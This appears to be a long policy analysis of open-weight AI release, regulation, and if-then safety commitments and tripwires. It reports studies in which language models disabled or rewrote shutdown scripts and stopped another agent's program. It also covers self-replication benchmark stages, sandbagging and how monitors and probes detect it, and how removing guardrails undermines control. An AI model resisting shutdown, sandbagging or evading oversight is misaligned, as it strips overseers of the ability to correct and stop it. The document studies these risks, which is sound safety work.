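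That reason weakens once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a $5 billion safeguard would lower the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would save society $10 billion in expected losses, twice its price. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the safeguard would save it only $1 billion in expected damages. If it considers only its own money, it won't buy the safeguard. Its managers may have other reasons to buy it, since they would have to live through the catastrophe too. But liability alone gives them too little reason, and the shortfall grows with the size of the harm.

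### Whether the lesson is laboratory security

A lot of evidence supports Sanfilippo's view that the main danger lies inside the laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A ban on open models would not have prevented the accident.

Secure laboratories are only part of the answer. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how the model was inclined to behave) as of security. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model keeps its inclinations but runs outside the laboratory's security.

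OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since it shows that much of the safety lay outside the model. An open release can lose that safety, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without those instructions and software, either out of malice or because they don't know they matter.

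Sanfilippo's reply also defends only half of the case for open models. If the lesson is that laboratories need better security, that is a reason to leave open release alone, but a law requiring better security would still regulate developers. Sanfilippo accepts this and wants "strong common rules" for what happens inside labs. LeCun and Ng would have to make an exception to their principle to support such a law.

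### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI development company by company rather than model by model. Their rules would apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. Lawmakers would not have to decide which computations count as training, or how much a developer can change a model before it becomes a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug companies, because much of the risk comes from how a company guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally. Once a drug company has tested and shipped a drug, nothing the company does later will normally make those pills more dangerous. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole.

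Such rules could have applied to the July incident. One proposed rule would require companies to regularly disclose any dangerous new behaviour in models they are still training, which would include what OpenAI's team saw in May. The spending threshold would spare the start-ups and volunteers that Ng worries about. But the rules would not satisfy LeCun, who objects to regulating research, because a company would have duties before it had a product.

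The proposal does much less about open weights. Once weights are published, the developer can no longer make them riskier but anyone else can, which isn't true of a drug or a bank. The gang that attacks hospitals would not be covered, because it doesn't spend $1 billion a year on AI, and neither would a developer that spends $200 million and publishes a strong model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for a future in which models well behind the leaders could help many people make biological weapons. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work unless other countries adopted them too. They are more confident about making society harder to attack.

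In 2026 the executive branch was actively considering a version of this idea, according to Lawfare. A self-regulatory body would set rules that legally bind all leading AI developers. California's bill to follow SB 1047 was milder, requiring developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but setting no standard for them to meet, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The advocacy group ARI complained in 2026 that no American law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. OpenAI's new safeguards are therefore largely its own choice.

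Gaps in the rules on use don't prove that rules on development would work better. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that regulating applications within a country is broadly feasible and already happening, but that regulating the development of leading models worldwide is much harder, partly because it is hard to verify what developers are doing. Supporters of open models can fairly ask for evidence that a rule could be enforced before they accept its drawbacks.

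### Which gaps depend on capability

The lending case hardly depends on how strong the model is, because a bank that uses the most powerful model is as easy to find as one that uses a spreadsheet, and the remedy is the same. For harms like this, Ng's preference for rules on use would still make sense even if the premise of weak models turned out to be false.

Anonymous attackers are a problem even with weak models. Somebody who makes fake sexual images with a downloaded image generator can be as hard to trace as a hacker. As models become more capable, the people who aren't caught can do more damage. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model and the police catch 100 of them. If each of the others does $10,000 of damage, the total is $9 million. If the police catch just as many, but each of the others has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 billion of damage, the expected total is $9 billion,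 a thousand times as much.

The same is true of models that misbehave in testing. OpenAI compares the July agents with a well-known program from about ten years ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program scored points by hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. Like the July agents, it raised its score in a way nobody intended, and it did so before anyone had put it to use, so no rule on use would have applied. No such rule was needed, because the program could only steer a boat in a game.

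## Whether the case answers the risk of losing control of AI

Anyone could have switched off the boat-racing program, so it didn't threaten human control. Bengio and colleagues say that losing control of an AI system requires three conditions: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so and an opportunity. A sceptic needs to refute only one, and LeCun disputes all three. He says that language models are too weak, that machines have no drive to dominate unless somebody builds one in, and that engineers will add guardrails gradually as systems improve.

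All three answers could be right without giving anyone a reason to publish weights. A model too weak to escape is just as weak on its developer's own servers, so its weakness makes open release less dangerous without making it better than keeping the model closed.

LeCun supports openness mainly to prevent power from concentrating in proprietary AI. In 2024, he called this concentration a much bigger danger than everything else, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Even if he is right, the risk of losing control of AI may not be small.

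### Ability

A system that could copy itself onto other computers would keep running after its operator switched off the original. UK AISI tests parts of this ability with a benchmark called RepliBench, which covers four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and renting computers from a cloud provider.

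UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying installed. UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

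The benchmark tests the parts separately. UK AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate by itself, but that success on every part wouldn't prove that it can. The tests are therefore better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. If a model has a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, and the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Improving to 90% at each stage raises that to 66%, so a model can stay poor at the whole task for a long time and then improve quickly.

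For the open models of 2026, the sceptics' answer still looks fairly good. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the August version of DeepSeek's leading open-weight model had limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But this answer again depends on the models being weak, so it holds only while they stay weak. CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, estimated that the April version of the model was about eight months behind the leading models.

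Publishing a model's weights can also make escape easier, because the model no longer has to steal them from its developer. Removing that stage, one of four, raises the chance in the example from 13% to 22%.

UK AISI has also measured how much outsiders can add to a model's abilities after its release. It compared models with little extra software to models with the best software outsiders had built around them. In late 2024, the outside software raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. The difference has since shrunk, at least on that benchmark. Outsiders can add to closed models' abilities too, but the developers of those models can withdraw them.

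### Tendency

LeCun told TIME that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system will want to take control. He said the smartest people are not the ones who want to dominate others. In his view, humans have that drive because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which he described as not social, don't have it. He said people will set the goals of AI systems, and he thought giving them a goal of dominating us would be stupid. He added that it would be useless, because nobody would buy the product.

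A system could resist its operators even if he is right that intelligence does not bring a desire to rule. An agent cannot finish its job after somebody switches it off, so disabling the switch can help it finish.

*Shutdown Resistance in LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models, each given a simple task in an environment with a mechanism that would shut it down. Several models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to complete the task, including the closed models GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sabotage rate reached 97% in some sets of trials, even though the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere. The rate varied greatly between models and also depended on the wording and placement of the instructions.

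Concordia AI ran a similar test on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI reports that the two agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. The model worked in an environment that contained a script for switching it off once its task was done (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). It rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. In one case without added guardrails, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

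Fangcun AI, another safety group in Beijing, tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, it disabled the software in only 2%. In a longer task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere with that program.

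These results are hard to apply to ordinary use, because models often recognise that they are being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of Concordia AI's unguarded shutdown runs. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might treat the script as part of a puzzle it is meant to solve. Concordia AI cautions against reading the behaviour as intent. The 40% is also a share of test cases that Concordia AI designed to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often users would be unable to switch the model off.

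Fangcun's result partly supports LeCun. If a single instruction to allow shutdown lowers the rate from 39% to 2%, the model was more likely trying to finish its job than defending its own existence. But the operator still has a problem if an agent disables its off switch when nobody has thought to forbid it.

Closed models do the same thing, so open release can't be the cause. The tendency comes from training and is in the weights whether or not the developer publishes them.

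Open release does change the model's protections, because DeepSeek's own guardrails don't come with the weights. In 1,000 cases like Concordia AI's, the difference between 40% and 12% would mean 280 more rewritten scripts. Careful users can recover some of that protection by adding an instruction, and Fangcun's test suggests that one sentence may be enough for its model. But others won't add one, and the trials with GPT-5 and other models show that such instructions don't always work.

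People also retrain open models for customer service, programming or fun, and each change could raise or lower a model's tendency to resist shutdown. If people publish 300 altered versions, and each independently has a 1% chance of acquiring a strong tendency to evade control, the chance that at least one acquires it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The versions wouldn't be independent, since they share an original, but a developer who tests only the original learns little about the worst of the altered versions. Concordia AI used DeepSeek's API, so even its unguarded figure of 40% is for the model as DeepSeek trained it. Somebody who retrained the model to ignore shutdown could presumably raise that figure.

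### LeCun's objective-driven design

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for AI systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He explained the difference at a July 2025 conference, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that current language models don't really have objectives. The user states an objective in the prompt, but this is "a very weak specification" because what the model does with it depends entirely on its training.

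His alternative is a system that compares possible plans and picks the one with the lowest cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes the parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts what each sequence would lead to. A cost module then scores the predictions. Part of the cost module is hard-wired, so training can't change it. This part plays the role of pain and hunger in animals. Another part, the critic, learns to predict what the hard-wired cost will be.

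In simplified notation, which is not LeCun's own, the system chooses the plan

*a*\* = argmin [*C*(*a*) + Σ λᵢ*G*ᵢ(*a*)]

*C*(*a*) is the task cost of plan *a*, which is high if the plan leaves the job undone. Each *G*ᵢ(*a*) measures how badly the plan breaks guardrail *i*, and λᵢ is the weight given to that guardrail. "Argmin" means the plan with the smallest total.

Suppose an agent is halfway through a job when its operator starts to shut it down. It could disable the shutdown script and finish, with a task cost of 0 and a guardrail violation of 1, or let the operator stop it, with a task cost of 10 and a violation of 0. If λ is 5, the agent disables the script, because the total is 5 for disabling it and 10 for stopping. If λ is 50, the total for disabling the script rises to 50, so the agent stops. At the conference LeCun described a stricter version, in which the system can only accomplish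 its objective "subject to the guardrails", which amounts to making λ so large that the agent would never violate a guardrail to finish a task.

LeCun's design has an advantage over a language model because it would check every plan against the guardrails before acting, whatever the prompt. A language model refuses harmful requests because its training made refusal likely, and a clever prompt can get around that.

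The hard part is writing the guardrails, because "don't harm anyone" is much harder to define than "don't edit this script." The critical essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* locates the difficulty in the hard-wired cost. It accepts that LeCun's design might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem that is still unsolved.

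Even a well-written guardrail is only as reliable as the system's predictions, because the system scores each plan by its predicted effects. Searching through many plans makes this problem worse. Suppose 1,000 harmful plans would each score better on the task than any safe plan, and the world model has a 0.1% chance of mistaking each one for a safe plan. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful plan passes the check. The system would then choose a harmful plan, because it would score better than every safe one.

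LeCun told the conference that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. He expects to build systems at the level of a rat or a cat before reaching human level, which would give engineers time to learn. That plan is reasonable for a developer that keeps its early versions private and corrects them, but it is less helpful if the developer releases each version as soon as it works.

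A more immediate difficulty is that nobody can download a powerful system of this kind. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are language models, so they lack the sort of guardrails that LeCun proposes, and he says himself that instructions control such models only weakly. Good design therefore cannot be his reason for not worrying about them. He gave a different reason at the conference, where he said that chatbots needed no regulation like that for medical systems because the risk of major harm was small, given what they could do at the moment. His answer to loss of control therefore depends on the models being weak, at least for those that developers publish.

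### Who can remove the guardrails

Suppose LeCun's design works and a company publishes the weights and code of a system built on it. Anyone with the code can set every λᵢ to zero. In the shutdown example, disabling the script then has a cost of 0, while stopping still has a cost of 10, so the agent disables the script. This might even be easier than retraining a language model, because the guardrails would be a separate part of the program.

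Some people would remove guardrails without meaning any harm. A guardrail changes what the system does only by ruling out the plan that would have done the task best, so whenever it does, the system performs a little worse. An impatient user might remove a guardrail that keeps getting in the way.

TIME's interviewer put a similar case to LeCun, asking what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, better-behaved AIs would take down an AI that behaved badly, by accident or on purpose, much as police and armies deal with people who behave badly. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly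 on force. He considered guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

But for the good AIs to be smarter than the bad one, their owners need an advantage that the bad one's owner lacks. If everybody downloads the same model, that advantage can't be the weights. It could be a stronger model that somebody has kept private, but then public safety depends on the closed developers whose power LeCun wants to limit. It could also be computing power. LeCun has a better case here, because governments and large companies own far more processors than a lone troublemaker, so they could run many more copies and search for trouble constantly.

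Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they find the rogue system and whether it has spread by then. A dozen police officers can surround a gunman because he is in one place, but a program that has learned to replicate can be on a thousand computers, and its opponents have to find every copy.

LeCun also told TIME that there are millions of ways to build AI that would be bad or dangerous, and that the question is whether there is a way for it to go right. That is nearly the right question for a single developer with a closed system, because one good design would be enough. The bad ways also matter when a model is released openly, because other people will choose how to modify it.

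### Opportunity and the turbojet

LeCun's last answer, that progress will be gradual, concerns the opportunity to do damage. In a post quoted in Wright's *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief* (2024), he claimed that people worry about AI only because they believe in a "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute somebody turns on a superintelligent system. Wright objects that many critics worry about dangers that do not require a hard take-off. Some of his examples are misuse, but he also mentions people who mean no harm but take too many risks and unleash chaos by accident. An agent that copies itself onto other machines over several weeks would be an accident of this kind.

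LeCun compares gradual progress in AI to that of jet engines. Engineers have worked for decades on making jet engines reliable, and he expects them to do the same for AI. At the 2025 conference, he said that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as your next jetliner was to blow up. He was talking about future systems with built-in guardrails, so the break-in at Hugging Face a year later doesn't refute him.

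Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, interviewing LeCun, pointed out that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass careful tests and get official approval. That is true, but those rules govern how AI is used, so they don't cover a model that is still being tested.

The comparison also leaves out a difference in scale. LeCun's probability is for one flight. If AI agents went badly wrong once in ten million tasks and did a billion tasks a day, there would be 100 serious failures a day. Aviation can tolerate very rare failures because a crash does limited damage and doesn't cause other planes to crash. That holds for AI as long as an agent that goes wrong can't do much damage or copy itself, so the comparison depends on the same premise that the models are weak.

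The developer of a closed model can withdraw it if it proves dangerous, much as regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. Once a model's weights are public, no one can switch off every copy. Each user can switch off only their own, and only if they hear about the problem and the switch works.

*Position* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems controllable, explains why this matters even for a well-trained model. Controllability is the ability to halt, constrain or redirect a system when it behaves unsafely. Good training makes unsafe behaviour less likely, but neither can replace the other. Blocking one action may not be enough, because an agent can accept the block and keep looking for another route to the same unsafe goal. A developer that watches its model can notice these later attempts. With an open model, they can be noticed only by the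 person running that copy, who may not be watching.

*Position* acknowledges that controllability creates problems, including who gets the authority to interrupt a system. LeCun's worry about power applies here, because a company that can switch off every copy of a runaway model can also cut off every hospital that uses a well-behaved one. Somebody who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could reasonably prefer a world without such a switch, but they would have to accept that it won't be there if they are wrong.

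China is home to most of the leading open-weight developers, and its government has become more worried about losing control of AI. In November 2026 it warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and that this could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). The warning is a government's judgement, and the shutdown tests are weaker evidence than its language suggests. But it shows that the fear of losing control extends beyond American companies that sell closed models.

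### What outside researchers can study and repair

Open release also makes some safety work easier. LeCun told the conference that a system's safety is very hard to assess without running the system locally and modifying it, and that open models have made many academic safety studies possible.

He is right about studies that look inside a model, because researchers need the weights for those. The shutdown tests don't need them, since Concordia AI and Fangcun both worked through an API. One reason to look inside a model is to check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test and could let a model hide a dangerous ability from its developer. UK AISI found that models can sandbag when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests for signs of models planning to sandbag unprompted and found none, though it warns that its method could miss some cases.

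UK AISI tried to catch sandbagging in two ways, by monitoring what the model writes, including its reasoning, and by using probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both methods became less accurate. Anyone can develop probes on an open model, but outsiders need the developer's permission and help to do so on a closed one.

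Outsiders can also repair an open model. If a university group finds a way to stop a model from disabling its off switch, the group can publish a corrected version the same day. Such repairs work better against loss of control than against misuse, because a hospital using the model, unlike an attacker, has good reason to install the update.

Some users will never hear of the corrected version, and others will keep the old one because their systems depend on it. That matters little if the worst an uncorrected copy can do is delete its owner's files. But if a single copy could replicate across the internet, correcting 99% of the copies would not be enough.

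It is also unclear how much of this work requires giving the weights to everyone. The drop in the probes' accuracy on the larger model suggests that researchers need access to strong models, because methods that work on weak ones may fail on them. A developer could provide that access by letting selected outsiders build and test probes for a closed model on its own machines, without releasing weights that can't be recalled. But the developer could turn away its critics, whereas anyone who has downloaded a DeepSeek model can examine it without asking the company's permission.

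## If-then commitments as a proposal both sides could accept

LeCun and Amodei disagree mainly about what AI systems will soon be able to do, and neither can prove his forecast. An if-then commitment lets people with different forecasts agree on a policy. They decide now what has to happen if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Until one does, developers carry on much as before.

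Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He isn't neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president, and he later led the rewriting of the company's safety policy.

### How an if-then commitment works

The commitment has four parts. The tripwire is an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. A test shows whether a model has that ability or is getting close to it. The third part is the protection the developer must then have in place. If the protection isn't ready, the developer has to delay the model's release, or even its further development.

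Karnofsky's main example is a tripwire for chemical and biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once it saw signs that the tripwire was near.

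The ideal test would be to give the model to a group of such people, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers could do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless germ. A human expert could stand in for a future model and advise volunteers by chat, which would show where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute is an exam in biology and chemistry.

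An exam is conclusive only when the model fails it. A model that can't answer basic questions won't be a good adviser on weapons, but one that answers them all might still be useless to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. In 2024, easy tests could still show that models were far from the tripwire. As models begin to pass those tests, developers need the expensive ones.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one of them, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon in question. If the model did well, no better test would remain, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume that the danger may well be real.

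For open models, he sees a case for a simpler rule that bars developers from publishing the weights of a model that reaches the tripwire, because anyone could remove its safeguards. But he leaves open whether this or any other commitment makes sense for open models. He writes that they have especially large benefits, and that some risks might justify tighter security at a closed developer but not the loss of those benefits. He mainly wants people to argue about where the tripwires should be and how to test for them, rather than about whether open models are good or bad.

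### What the two camps agreed on in 2024

In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment brought experts with a wide range of views on open models to Bellagio in Italy for several days of discussion. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the group agreed on. The 18 signatories included people from Meta and Hugging Face as well as from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though not LeCun, Ng or Amodei.

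They agreed that open and closed models both have a legitimate role and will coexist. They knew of no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published a model that it clearly shouldn't have. But they also agreed that some future models, and perhaps a few existing ones, could pose risks that outweigh their benefits and the available safeguards. They recommended "precautionary friction" for those models, such as releasing them in stages or first giving selected outsiders limited access.

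This is close to an if-then commitment, since it permits open release except for dangerous models. The signatories treated the good record of open release as a fact about the models that existed in 2024, without assuming it would hold for every later model.

They also listed 17 open questions, and an if-then commitment has to answer several of them. They didn't know how well the first thresholds set by AI companies were working, whether thresholds should be numbers or descriptions, or what protections besides withholding the weights might exist. Some hoped that better tests would show how close a model was to a danger zone, while others expected people to keep disagreeing about where the danger zone was. The agreement didn't commit the signatories or their employers to anything.

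### What the commitment costs a sceptic

Karnofsky thought an if-then commitment could appeal to both sides. Someone who expects dangerous models soon would expect it to bring important protections soon. A sceptic would expect it to bring little more than some testing, because models that stay weak would not reach the tripwire.

LeCun could accept an if-then commitment without contradicting himself, since he told the Senate that not every model has to be open. The commitment also avoids one of Ng's objections, which was to rules that pick out models by the computing power used to train them. Its tripwire depends on what a model can do, so a huge but harmless model would pass. But it is still a rule on models, and Ng prefers rules on uses.

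But LeCun can't assume that no system will ever reach the tripwire, because the tripwire would also apply to the more capable systems his company is trying to build.

The cost to a sceptic is easy to estimate. Let *T* be the cost of testing a model, *D* the cost of a delay, *p* the chance that the model really has the dangerous ability, and *f* the chance that the tests raise an alarm about a model that doesn't. If the tests catch every dangerous model, the expected cost is

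*T* + *pD* + (1 − *p*)*fD*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests cost $5 million, a delay costs $2 billion and the sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance of crossing the tripwire. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the expected cost is $5 million + 2% × $2 billion = $45 million. That is modest for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Now suppose the tests wrongly flag 10% of harmless models. This adds 98% × 10% × $2 billion = $196 million, raising the total to $241 million. Most of the cost now comes from false alarms, and confidence that models are weak hardly reduces it. Someone certain that no model will reach the tripwire still expects to pay $205 million. Halving the false-alarm rate would save the sceptic $98 million, while lowering the 2% to zero would save only $36 million. Whether sceptics accept the commitment therefore depends on how far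 they trust the tests as well as on their forecasts.

The sceptic may still think the commitment is good insurance. If a delay would prevent all the harm, the commitment is worth $45 million as long as releasing a model past the tripwire would do more than $2.25 billion of damage on average, because 2% of $2.25 billion is $45 million. Counting the false alarms raises that threshold to about $12 billion. Karnofsky looked for tripwires where the threat had a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real chance of doing more than $100 billion. Many of these would be worth it even to somebody who gives them a 2% chance if the tests are accurate, but fewer would if the tests are unreliable.

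The agreement could also break down when a test raises an alarm. Out of 1,000 models, the sceptic expects 20 real alarms and 98 false ones, so any given alarm has only a 17% chance of being real. Somebody who thinks each model has a 50% chance of crossing the tripwire expects 500 real alarms and 50 false ones, which makes that chance 91%. Both accepted the same commitment and trust the test equally, but the sceptic now thinks a $2 billion delay is probably a waste.

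A second test would help. Suppose it costs $20 million, developers run it only after the first test raises an alarm, and it has the same 10% rate of false alarms. If the two tests make independent mistakes, only about 10 of the 1,000 models would cause a false alarm on both. The sceptic's expected cost falls to about $67 million, and an alarm on both tests has a 67% chance of being real. This is a good reason to develop Karnofsky's limit evals early, even though they are expensive. But they would help less if both tests made the same mistakes, such as overrating a model that had memorised similar tasks.

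### Vague thresholds

If-then commitments work only if people know what level of danger triggers them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for danger. Many policies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful.

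Companies can also make a threshold vaguer later. Google DeepMind's policy once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version mentioned only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Some companies measure a model's danger against what competitors have released, so their threshold can change without anyone rewriting the policy.

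The scores cover what companies promise in public, and a company may do more or less than that in private. The study also shows that thresholds can be precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a leap as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

A precise threshold also needs a precise measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic described one of its thresholds in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers found the wording unclear, and Anthropic (2026) published a clearer definition in April. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3 by that autumn. METR used its own index and starting date, so its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. But with a range that wide and a threshold set at a factor of 2, a sceptic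 and a worried person can each say the evidence supports them.

### What later users can add

Karnofsky acknowledges that tests can also miss abilities that users later bring out in a model. He wants skilled testers to try hard to get the best performance out of a model, and he suggests a buffer so that developers are warned before a model reaches the tripwire. An early version of Anthropic's policy, for example, required a new test whenever the effective computing power used in training had grown fourfold, and aimed for a buffer large enough to cover sixfold growth.

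Such a buffer covers the time until the next test. With a closed model, the developer can test again next year and add protection if it has to. With an open model, the buffer must cover every improvement users make for as long as the model is in use. Suppose the tripwire is at 100 points on some test, the alarm goes off at 80, and a new model scores 75. If outside improvements raise its score by 15% a year, it will score 86 after one year, 99 after two and 114 after three. To keep an open model below the tripwire for three years, the developer would have to set the alarm at about 66. The alarm would then go off for a larger number of harmless models, and false alarms were already the main drawback for the sceptic.

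Most of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed have barely dealt with this problem. Seven scored 10% or less on accounting for what further training and tools could add to a model.

### When no protection exists

A closed developer whose model reaches the tripwire can add the required protection and then sell access. An open developer may have no lasting protection to add, in which case a rule against release without protection would bar it from releasing the weights at all.

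The sceptic's expected cost rises if keeping the weights private loses $10 billion in benefits, as in Ana and Ben's example, instead of $2 billion. It becomes $205 million with perfect tests and about $1.2 billion with 10% false alarms. A commitment that looks the same for everybody therefore costs supporters of open release much more than it costs closed developers, so those supporters can fairly ask for better tests than closed developers need before accepting it.

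The ban would still cover only models that reached the tripwire, and it need not be permanent. Bateman and colleagues mention research on safeguards that are harder to remove, encrypted weights, and models that would stop working under certain conditions, though none of these is ready to rely on. They also suggest protections outside the model, such as better defences against diseases and cyberattacks.

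Protections outside the model look more promising for open models. Karnofsky notes that strict enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might make a weapon impossible to build even with expert advice. A commitment could therefore let developers publish a model that can give such advice once those controls work well. Narayanan and Kapoor should like that version, since it ties release to the resilience they recommend. But no developer can set up those controls alone, so its release would have to wait for governments and suppliers to act.

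### Who writes the tests

AI companies set most of the tripwires that existed in 2024 and, as Karnofsky noted, gave little explanation of how they chose them. If such rules became law, the largest companies could help write tests that suit their own models and burden everyone else's. Mark Zuckerberg made this charge of regulatory capture in July 2026.

The cost of testing partly supports the charge. Tests that cost $5 million add 1% to a $500 million training budget but 50% to a $10 million one. A company that sells closed models also gains if a tripwire keeps a free competitor off the market, even if it proposed the tripwire for other reasons.

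Cheap tests could remove much of the burden, because the developer of a small model that fails an easy biology exam wouldn't need to pay for a laboratory trial. Governments can also do the testing, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Bateman and colleagues warn that companies may capture governments too, and that very few governments can run useful tests. But a government institute that publishes its methods is easier to check than a company that tests its own product. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

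Supporters of open models could ask to help write the tests. A committee that included Hugging Face and university researchers would have good reason to look for false alarms, which closed developers have less reason to worry about.

### Whether developers keep the promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how weak a voluntary commitment can be. Published in 2023, it was the first prominent policy built on if-then commitments. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

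GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two of the company's reasons for changing the policy. If Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or even a pause.

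Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But one reader replied that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

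Karnofsky anticipated part of this in his 2024 paper, where he wrote that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that regulation would eventually be necessary. He also suggested escape clauses, which let a developer drop its commitment if a competitor without one is close to building a more capable model. Such clauses are understandable, but they allow a single reckless competitor to release everyone else from their commitments.

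The revision is strong evidence against relying on promises, especially since Anthropic had been more willing than most companies to make them. It is weaker evidence against a law, which would also bind a company's domestic competitors. Foreign competitors would remain a problem, and several leading open-model developers are Chinese. A law also wouldn't remove the reason to hide bad news unless outside testers, rather than each company, decided whether a model had reached the tripwire.

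### Tripwires that models may have passed already

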